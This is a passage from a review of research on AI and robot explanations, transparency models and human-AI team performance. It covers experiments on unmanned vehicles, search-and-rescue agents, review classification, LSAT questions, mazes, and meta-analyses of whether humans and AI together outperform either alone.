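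The evidence on understanding is also stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. With the simplest correction, a result would need a p-value below 0.005. The plan panel's benefit for predictions meets this threshold both with the touch panel (p = 0.002) and without it (p = 0.004), but none of the differences in trust do. However, the prediction test favoured the plan panel, because the panel showed students the sequence of actions they later had to predict.

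More trust was not necessarily better here. All the groups saw the same success and failure, and the ratings do not show whether 82 or 72 was closer to the robot's real ability. Since the students only watched the robot, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone work with it.

The text differed from the plan panel in detail and timing, and either difference could explain the lower trust. LeMasurier (2024) found that people trusted a robot more when it predicted and explained problems in advance than when it explained failures afterwards. They also rated the advance explanations as easier to understand.

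### Why the two robots needed different explanations

Explanations of what the robot sensed helped the scouting robot's teammates but made little difference to the students who watched the bottle-opening robot. A likely reason is that the two groups had different tasks. The scout's teammates had to judge whether a single assessment was right, and the errors came from a sensor. The students had to predict the robot's next action, which depends largely on the order of the steps. The touch panel might have been more useful if they had been asked why the robot failed to unlock a cap, because the video did not show how hard the gripper pressed.

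The form of the explanations differed too. A report that the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation is easy to understand, while a coloured picture of a gripper takes some interpretation. Edmonds and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their original 163 students for not understanding the touch panel. The poor result may therefore be due to the picture rather than the information in it.

### Later studies of robots

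Few later experiments directly compare the two kinds of content. Fernandes and Sardinha wrote in 2026 that research on explainable AI and research on human-agent teams had remained largely disconnected.

*Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, compares evidence with advice from a simulated drone. In the study's game, a person looks for mines hidden under boxes while wearing a headset that projects information onto the floor. The drone's sensor misses 1 percent of mines and gives a false alarm for 10 percent of empty boxes. If one box in 20 contains a mine, only about a third of the boxes that set off the sensor contain one. The drone combines its readings into a probability for each box, as the scouting robot does for each building.

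Participants saw a heat map of these probabilities, arrows to the box they should search next, or both. They found the combination more trustworthy and easier to interpret than either display alone. They finished faster with the arrows or the combination than with the heat map alone. They departed from the recommended route more often with the combination than with the arrows alone, which is an advantage only if they did so when the route was poor. The arrows gave no goals or reasons, so the study does not show what a cognitive explanation would have added.

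*PerceptTwin* (2026) comes closer to comparing perception with planning. Participants saw either the raw three-dimensional map from a robot's sensors or a simulation of the robot carrying out its plan in a reconstruction of the scene, and predicted whether the plan would succeed. The simulation seems to have been especially helpful for plans with inconsistent steps. In one, a one-armed robot tried to open a fridge while already holding a mug. The researchers suspect that people who read the command "pick up" imagine someone with two hands, even when they know the robot has only one.

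Other robots combine both kinds of content in a single answer. The care robot in *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) logs what it senses, concludes and does, and the causes of each event. If someone asks why it started talking to a resident called Jose about the menu, a language model puts the three logged causes into words: the robot had detected Jose, he had not chosen a menu yet, and it was not time for therapy. In an experiment with 30 participants, people preferred explanations that also took account of the question's wording and the role of the person asking, such as a nurse or a relative. The experiment did not test whether people needed to hear what the robot had sensed, what it had concluded, or both.

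People seem to expect both kinds of content from robots. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK to write the explanations they would expect from a household robot. Most of the 1,800 answers attributed mental abilities to the robot, chiefly perception ("The fridge was empty"), desire ("To keep the plant healthy") and thinking. Such answers were more common when the robot looked more human. Few answers mentioned feelings, unlike in Kaptein's study of robots in upsetting situations. This supports the suspicion that the situations in Kaptein's study prompted the emotion words.

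The perceptions in these answers were mostly plain facts about the surroundings. Kopecka and Such sorted the answers into categories, none of which covers how sure the robot is. Yet confidence values helped the scouting robot's teammates about as much as sensor readings did, so people may not think to ask for information that would improve their decisions.

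## Unmanned vehicles and search and rescue: how much to explain, and to whom

If people do not think to ask for useful information, designers must decide what an agent should tell them unprompted. Armed forces face this problem when they want one operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles. The operator has to judge each plan quickly, often while doing other work. A rescuer searching a disaster area with a robot has even less time to read.

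### Three levels of transparency

Many studies of this problem use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) present it in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* and base it on Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation in three steps: they perceive what is there, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. A fighter pilot, for example, notices three enemy aircraft, works out from their positions what they are trying to do, and predicts whether they will attack. Chen and colleagues want an agent's display to help people perceive, understand and predict the agent's own behaviour.

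The table applies the model to a plan that uses a drone called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther to find a man. The reasons, predictions and uncertainties paraphrase messages from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, describes the experiment.

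| Level | Question | What the display tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What does the agent propose? | Send Hawk and Panther along the routes on the map. |
| 2 | Why? | Hawk is the fastest drone, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both search well in poor visibility. |
| 3, prediction | What does it expect to happen? | Hawk will arrive first, and Panther will move quickly on the base road. |
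| 3, uncertainty | What is it unsure about? | The search could take any length of time, but the plan assumes a short one. |

An operator who has just heard that the man is hiding can see that the last assumption is doubtful, which the map alone would not show.

The model's levels do not correspond to the distinction between perceptual and cognitive explanations. Level 1 includes the agent's goals, level 2 can contain both its aims and the facts it relies on, and the uncertainty at level 3 resembles a confidence value.

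More levels are not always better. Chen and colleagues note that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, without the reasons. They want appropriate reliance and do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since it should lower trust in an unreliable agent.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intentions. Participants received such information in messages, so they had grounds for overruling the agent.

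Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, which showed the basic plan, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, people accepted about 76 percent of the right recommendations when they saw only the plan, 87 percent with reasons, and 89 percent with reasons and uncertainty. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Only five recommendations per display were right, so the rise from 76 to 87 percent means the average person accepted about half a recommendation more.

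Mercado and colleagues report that performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the group that developed the model, adds that people were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when they had the fullest display. Information about uncertainty barely affected how often they accepted right plans, so the case for including it depends mainly on whether it helped them reject wrong ones.

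Trust rose even though the agent was wrong in more than a third of the missions. The 2018 review suggests that an agent can gain people's trust by showing how uncertain its recommendations are, because people then come to rely on it to flag when it might be wrong. That would be a good reason to trust the agent's warnings, but not to trust its plans more in general.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar task in which operators had to defend a military base. They again made better decisions and calibrated their trust better when the agent was more transparent, and their workload did not increase significantly. But this time they took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read.

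It is unclear which information made the difference, because the two sources describe the three displays differently. The 2020 article lists basic information, basic information with reasons, and basic information with reasons and uncertainty. The 2018 review, which calls Stowers's work a replication of Mercado's, lists reasons, reasons with predictions, and reasons with predictions and uncertainty. If the review is right, every display included reasons, so the experiment could show only the effect of adding predictions and uncertainty.

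### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a later experiment with more decisions per person, separates reasons from confidence. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose the better of two vehicles based on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's values. The software's advice was right 75 percent of the time.

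With low transparency, students saw how the software weighted the three factors. With high transparency, they also saw which environmental conditions it had considered and how these would affect both vehicles. For example, suppose one vehicle would arrive in 20 minutes and the other in 25, but rain will delay the first by 10 minutes. If speed is by far the most important factor, the second vehicle is better. A student who sees that the software has ignored the rain can correct the mistake without repeating the whole calculation.

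High transparency made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. In the experiment by Stowers and colleagues, by contrast, explanations took extra time. One possible reason for the difference is that the display here spared the students some work. Chen and colleagues had suggested that calculated predictions could offset part of the burden of reading.

Half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall effect on their accuracy. When the software was less confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. The income-prediction experiment described earlier had a similar result.

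Giving reasons does not always help people notice errors either. The 2024 paper cites two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in which greater transparency improved decisions mainly because people accepted more correct advice, and much less because they rejected wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent advice rejected wrong advice less often and became worse at telling it from correct advice. An operator may see a detailed explanation, assume the plan is sound, and not check the details.

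### When one more detail makes things worse

The 2018 review describes two experiments in which one extra detail seems to have cancelled the benefit of an explanation. Participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. The shortest message gave only the suggestion. A longer one added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and the longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour.

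In the first experiment, participants had information about the original route but not about the alternative. Seeing the agent's reason for a suggestion helped them choose better routes and made them less likely to accept suggestions uncritically. Participants who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those who saw no reason. Yet both of these groups reported more trust in the agent than those who saw only the reason.

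The age of a fog report is relevant because fog may clear within an hour, but an hour-old report could still be correct. The review suggests that this ambiguity caused the problem, so a clearer message, such as "the fog has probably lifted", might have had a different effect.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. They could already compare the routes, so they had less need of the agent's reasons, and the reasons no longer helped overall. They even seemed to worsen the decisions of people who had said they tended to rely on automation uncritically.

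More information helped in a study of how well people understood a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants monitored the robot and answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen to it next. They understood its reasons and predicted its future state better with all three levels than with the first two. Adding uncertainty did not improve their answers further. Trust was also highest with all three levels, and workload did not differ. Participants only watched the robot, so the study does not show whether their better understanding would have helped a team. The questions also matched what the display showed, as in several of the tests of understanding described earlier.

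Bhaskara reviewed five studies from this period and found that giving operators reasons generally improved their performance, but that adding further information sometimes reduced it. The studies are hard to compare because each added different information. At the highest level of explanation, one study added a prediction of how each route would affect a team's overall use of resources, while another added the age of a report. The studies therefore provide little support for a general rule about how much to explain, and suggest that designers should test each piece of information separately.

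### Six displays in a missile-defence game

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) compared displays for a task that leaves almost no time to read. The 180 participants defended cities by shooting down missiles, about 30 percent of which were not heading for a city. Drifting clouds hid part of the screen. In some sessions, an agent did the aiming, and the player could take over at any time. The agent made the wrong choice in 20 percent of its decisions.

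The researchers designed two displays for each level of the transparency model. One was meant to be descriptive, giving people information to make their own decision, and the other prescriptive, guiding them towards a particular choice. Six groups of 30 people used one display each. The table shows how their results changed when they had the display but still aimed for themselves, compared with playing without help.

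| Display | Level and type | Change in share of dangerous missiles hit | Change in share of hits that were dangerous missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1, prescriptive | −1 point | −1 point |
| Numbers showing which missiles to hit first | 1, descriptive | +4 points | +5 points |
| Squares that are larger for more urgent threats | 2, prescriptive | +7 points | +1 point |
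| Predicted paths of the missiles | 2, descriptive | +3 points | +5 points |
| Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | 3, prescriptive | −9 points | −1 point |
| Graph of the team's performance | 3, descriptive | 0 points | +2 points |

People hit significantly fewer dangerous missiles when shown the agent's plan than with four of the other displays. Numbers and predicted paths best helped people avoid harmless missiles. Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 explanations improve performance and that descriptive ones work better than prescriptive ones, although in one passage of their discussion they say prescriptive ones work better.

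In these results, a display's level is a poor guide to its value, because level 1 includes both the useful numbers and the useless shapes. The labels are also questionable. Numbers showing people which missiles to hit first are as much a recommendation as squares of different sizes, and both show the agent's priorities. Yet the researchers classified the numbers as descriptive, explaining what the agent is doing, and the squares as prescriptive, explaining why. The comparison between descriptive and prescriptive explanations may therefore partly reflect differences in display design.

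People's trust did not rise with their performance. When they aimed for themselves, they played much better with the numbers than with the agent's plan, but they rated their trust at 3.72 out of 7 with the numbers and 4.05 with the plan. According to the abstract, level 2 explanations increased trust. But with the aiming agent switched on, the only significant difference in the results is that people who saw the threat shapes (level 1) trusted the agent less than people who saw its plan (level 3). The discussion reverses the direction of this difference.

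People who saw the plan also left more of the aiming to the agent than three of the other groups did. The lines showing where the agent will aim next may help someone who supervises it but distract someone who has to aim. Neither workload nor how aware people felt of the situation differed significantly between displays.

### Explanations that adapt during a rescue

If the right amount of information depends on the person and the moment, an agent could adjust its explanations as it works. *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Each of the 60 participants worked with an agent called RescueBot and had eight minutes to find victims and bring them to a drop zone. Critically injured victims were worth six points and mildly injured ones three. The person and the agent depended on each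 other for some sub-tasks, and had to carry critically injured victims together.

Whenever RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do. It could support the suggestion with a confidence value, the features that most influenced it, and a change in the situation that would have led to a different suggestion. All three are perceptual explanations. In an invented example, RescueBot suggests leaving a mildly injured victim for later, gives a confidence of 80 percent, names the victim's distance from the drop zone as the main reason, and adds that it would have suggested an immediate rescue if the victim had been closer.

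Three versions of the agent adjusted how much of this reasoning they gave:

| What the agent estimated | Basis of the estimate | When it gave more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How many suggestions the person had followed and rejected | When estimated trust fell |
| Performance | The difference between the predicted score and the actual score | When performance fell |
| Workload | Mental and emotional load during the task | When workload fell |

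In the opposite cases, each version gave less. A fourth version, used for comparison, varied the amount at random for each decision.

People whose explanations depended on their performance scored 19.2 points on average, compared with 25.0 for people who got the random version. The difference is about the number of points given for one critically injured victim. Yet the first group was more satisfied with the explanations (4.23 against 3.74). People whose agent adapted to trust or to workload reported more trust than those with the random version, but did not score significantly differently.

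Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the rule for performance backfired because the players who did worst had to read the most. Players who fell behind received longer explanations, which took time to read and could put them further behind, making the next explanation even longer. Shorter messages for players who are behind might work better when the problem is lack of time. But if they are behind because they have misunderstood something, shorter messages could leave out the information they need. The agent cannot tell from a low score which of these problems a player has.

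An agent that follows the rule for trust takes rejected suggestions as a sign of low trust and gives more reasons, even if the person was right to reject them. It might therefore talk people out of good decisions. To aim for calibrated trust, the agent would have to consider whether its suggestions were good.

The evidence for all these differences is modest. Each group had about 15 members, and the researchers compared three groups with the random version on five measures. None of the results would remain significant after the simplest correction for 15 comparisons. The experiment also lacked groups that received a fixed amount of explanation or no explanation, so it cannot show whether a simpler agent would have done as well as the adaptive ones.

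### Roles and responsibility

Designers can also adapt explanations to a person's role, so that the agent does not have to estimate anything during the task. Kap (2022) tried this in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style*, with 46 people who led a simulated rescue team. In a preliminary survey, people ranked types of explanation for several situations. One group of team leaders then received the highest-ranked types for each situation, and the other received random types.

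Leaders who received the selected types of explanation trusted the agent more, found it easier to understand and were more satisfied with its explanations. They were also more likely to feel that the agent took account of them. Team performance and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly. Because every participant was a team leader, the benefit may have come from choosing explanations that were popular in each situation, which other team members may also have liked.

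A person's role also determines whether they have to answer for a decision. Rescue teams face moral choices, such as whether to leave one victim waiting to reach another. Kap reports that van der Waa and colleagues recommended fitting explanations to people's roles in the team, and their 2021 work on moral decisions in human-agent teams shows why this matters. Someone who makes the final decision needs the agent's reasons early enough to question them, while someone who supervises an agent that decides for itself needs to know which cases call for intervention.

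RescueBot's explanations offer little to someone who has to justify leaving a victim behind. Its suggestions and explanations came from nine people who looked at dilemmas in the game, chose what to do and named the features that mattered most to them. A high confidence value based on their answers can show that these people agreed, but not that their choice was morally right. The person justifying the decision would need to know which considerations the agent took into account and which it left out.

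The 2025 studies of the care robot and the kitchen robot described earlier also propose adapting explanations to the person who asks and to what the user already expects. Neither tested whether this makes a team perform better.

### Telling people what the agent thinks of them

An agent that adapts to people relies on an estimate of them, which may be wrong. The 2018 review therefore extends the transparency model to make it two-way. The agent and the person should each share their goals, reasons and predictions, and keep each other informed about who is responsible for what. In the rescue game, for instance, a player could have corrected the agent if it had shown that it interpreted rejected suggestions as distrust.

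Guan (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations of Artificial Trust on Human-Agent Teamwork*, another Delft thesis, tested part of this idea in a rescue game. The agent estimated how far it could depend on the player and changed its behaviour accordingly. It explained both the estimate and the resulting decision to one group, and described only what it was doing to the other. For instance, to use an invented example, it might tell a player in the first group that it would remove an obstacle alone because the player had not come to help the last time.

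Which explanations the 40 participants received made no significant difference to their trust, satisfaction or team performance. The groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate effects, and some people may dislike hearing that an agent doubts them even if the information is useful. Across both groups, satisfaction with the explanations correlated strongly with trust in the agent. This does not show that better explanations would increase trust, because people who already trust an agent may judge its explanations more kindly.

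## Product reviews and law-school questions: whether person and AI together do better than either alone

The rescue experiments compared teams with one another. To test whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone (complementary performance), researchers need a task that each can do alone, such as judging whether a product review is favourable or answering exam questions.

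### Why the AI should be no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at experiments that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. In all eight they listed, the AI was better on its own. Three examples show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
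| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. In such an experiment, explanations raise people's scores whether they inform people or merely persuade them to accept the AI's answers.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. When the two are equally accurate, a person gains almost nothing by always following the AI. The person is also more likely to know some of the answers the AI gets wrong.

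### Three tasks and six conditions

The experiment had 1,626 participants, recruited online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative, and others did the same for 50 book reviews. A third group answered 20 four-option questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions right. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87 percent on beer reviews, 85 percent on book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT questions.

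About 100 people worked in each of these conditions:

- **No AI.**
- **Confidence only.** People saw the AI's answer and a confidence value.
- **One answer explained.** The software also highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
- **Two answers explained.** It highlighted the words for "positive" in one colour and those for "negative" in another.
- **Adaptive.** It explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was less so.
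- **Adaptive, written by an expert.** One of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight.

No software could produce sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so a researcher wrote all of them, each at most two sentences long. Because the preparation book explained only the right answers, the researcher made up arguments for the wrong ones, using the same tone so that they would sound just as good.

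People who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. The teams also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other tasks. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 2.2 percent higher than people alone on book reviews and 20.1 percent higher on the LSAT.

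No type of explanation led to significantly better results on any task than showing the AI's confidence alone. People who saw an explanation for one answer judged about 88 percent of the beer reviews correctly. The margin of error on the difference for beer reviews is about 1.5 percentage points either way, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely. But everyone who worked with the AI saw its confidence, so the experiment did not test what explanations would achieve without it.

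### How a gain and a loss cancel out

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. Averaging over both cases hides these opposite changes.

The two changes can cancel out, as in the invented example of 100 decisions. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about eight, so a loss of 10.5 percentage points on the eight wrong answers cancels a gain of 2 points on the 42 right ones.

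Explaining both answers weakened these effects, which is why Bansal and colleagues tried the adaptive version. In one case, the AI classified a book review as positive with only 62.7 percent confidence, so the adaptive display highlighted the most positive sentence and, as a counterargument, the most negative one. For each kind of review, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so most of its errors came with a counterargument. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

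This may be because the AI was still right about 18 of those 25 reviews, so people who became more sceptical of all its answers would reject more right answers than wrong ones. To benefit, they had to pick out the seven errors, and seeing the best sentence for each side does not settle which side is right.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The AI made most of these errors on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. Two partners with the same accuracy can help each other only if they make different mistakes, and there were few book reviews that people found hard and the AI got right, which would explain why the team gained so little on this task.

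Participants liked the expert explanations. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only confidence values. But the explanations did not make participants more accurate. The researchers did not test how well participants understood the AI.

### Making people think first

Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of participants' comments and found that 42 percent said they had used the explanations, but only 5 percent mentioned using them to check the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that this lack of checking is the main problem. Examining every explanation takes effort, so people instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and the mere presence of explanations improves that impression. The researchers tested cognitive forcing as a remedy.

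In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but tasted similar, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75 percent of the meals. Two designs showed the advice and its explanation at once, one of them with a confidence value when the AI was unsure. Three others made people think first: they had to click to see the advice, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

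| Outcome | No AI | Advice shown at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice, even though the errors were visible. The AI went wrong by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. A careful reader could have noticed if, for example, rice was in the picture but not on the list.

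Thinking first made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not improve their overall accuracy, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. As with the adaptive explanations, people became more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

The experiment also gives little direct evidence that people read the explanations more carefully. Every group with an AI received explanations, so participants who thought first may just have had their own answer to defend.

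When Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of design, people rated the system as significantly more complex if it made them think first, but the other three ratings, including trust in the AI and wish to use it again, did not differ significantly. The abstract says more broadly that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence that these designs mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking is mixed. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole task right more often if they had to think first (11 percent against 2), while the gain for others was not significant (6 percent against 3). But both groups improved at finding the ingredient.

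### The cost of checking

People may also skip an explanation because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when checking it is much easier than doing the task. Reading an argument for an exam answer can take about as much effort as thinking about the question, which would explain why such explanations had not helped.

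The researchers tested this with mazes, because they could vary the difficulty. Participants had to find which of four exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Five studies with 731 people in total produced these results:

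- **Harder mazes.** The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. In the largest mazes it also made people more accurate.
- **Harder explanations.** When the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, up, right", people followed wrong advice more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation.
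- **Obvious errors.** When the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody followed wrong advice, though only 15 people saw this version.
- **Higher pay.** People followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.
- **Value to users.** People put a higher value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

These studies show that people can avoid over-relying on explained advice. But the explanations were unusually helpful, because the advice was always wrong when the path went through a wall and right when the path was unbroken. Explanations of chest X-rays had no such reliable sign, because the text could describe the image accurately even when the suggested diagnosis was wrong.

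### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld's central claim in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted path does this because following a path is easier than finding one. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a passage from a trusted source stating that he was born in Ulm does it too.

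Highlighted words in a film review usually do not show a reader whether the AI has labeled the review correctly. Fok and Weld give the example of a review that praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that wrongly labels this review positive can highlight the praise, which is really there. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the AI, the reader may still have to judge the whole review. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer.

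What counts as verification depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which of three exits is nearest needs the paths to all three, not just one. If the outcome depends partly on chance, as with whether a borrower will repay a loan, no explanation can prove the prediction right.

On this view, an explanation does not have to reflect how the AI reached its answer. An argument the AI constructed afterwards is useful for a single decision if people can check it. Fok and Weld limit their claim to such decisions. People still need to know how a model works to find its faults or audit it.

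Their main evidence is a table of 29 earlier results. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of these, and they list complementary performance in all five. Of the 24 where they judge that it did not, 21 show no complementary performance. In the other three, including the two they list from Bansal and colleagues, the AI's answers and confidence were enough to produce complementary performance without explanations.

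This division looks almost too neat. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification when the results were already known. One of their five successes, a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber, is also among the eight studies in which Bansal and colleagues had found no complementary performance, on the grounds that the AI was better than top players. (Fok and Weld were both co-authors of that earlier paper.)

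The scouting robot is harder for the theory to explain. Its sensor readings could not prove that a building was safe, yet teammates who saw all three readings made better decisions than they would have by always following the robot. Fok and Weld can explain this because they treat verification as a matter of degree. But that makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers rate how checkable an explanation is before seeing its effect.

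The effort account and the verifiability account make the same prediction about mazes but different predictions about higher pay. Higher pay gives people a reason to check, but under the verifiability account it cannot help much if the explanation does not settle the question. The review experiment suggests this is right, since bonuses gave people a reason to aim for more than 90 percent and explanations still did not help. However, the bonuses were small, and the researchers did not vary them. A better test would vary both the pay and how easily people can check the explanations in the same experiment.

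Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on how each decision turned out. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person follows the AI and the AI is wrong, that is a mistake under the usual definition, even though following it was sensible. Fok and Weld propose judging whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time.

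A person's reliance on an AI can also be perfect by the usual definition without producing good results. For example, two people who recognise 80 and 50 percent of images on their own might use an AI that recognises only 10 percent. If both can tell exactly when the AI is right, the first reaches 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 percent and the second 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 percent. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to measure how well the person and AI do together.

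### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To make different tasks comparable, it usually expresses each result as a standardised difference such as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with an AI average about 75.

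Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared people working alone, with AI advice, and with explained advice. People performed better with explained advice than alone, but the researchers found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. The second comparison matters more here because it isolates the effect of the explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pools data from 4,589 participants but compares explained advice with unaided decisions, so a gain can come entirely from the advice.

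Two larger analyses by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
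|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The last figure for 2026 is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. For that analysis, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some disappointing results went unpublished.

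The averages in the 2024 analysis combine cases where people were better than the AI with cases where the AI was better. In the first group, people and AI together did better than people alone (+0.46). In the second, they did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 percent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. If so, combinations that do better than either alone will become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks, unless people and AI work together differently.

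The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a set of options, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). Combinations did significantly better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, than on these choice tasks, but their gain over the better of the two alone (+0.19) was not significant.

The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence values made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less emphasis on them. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This does not show that explanations caused the larger gain, because experiments with and without them differed in other ways, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result also covers only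 the improvement over people alone, and explanations that persuade people to follow a better AI would produce the same pattern. Bansal and colleagues had identified this problem in the earlier experiments.

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, reports a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, though explanations do not raise trust in every situation. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a test of how well they understood the features behind the AI's advice did perform better. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching people about the features would improve their decisions.

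### What averages over different explanations hide

A meta-analysis of whether "explanations" help would group the path through a maze with the highlighted words in a review. Suppose one experiment tests an explanation that people can check and finds a gain of 10 percentage points, while nine experiments of the same size test explanations that people can't check and find no gain. The average gain is one point, which isn't the effect of either kind. This imbalance is realistic, since 18 of the 29 results in Fok and Weld's table come from explanations that list or highlight influential features. The studies of trust vary even more and include 17 on data governance and ethics and 18 on interface design.

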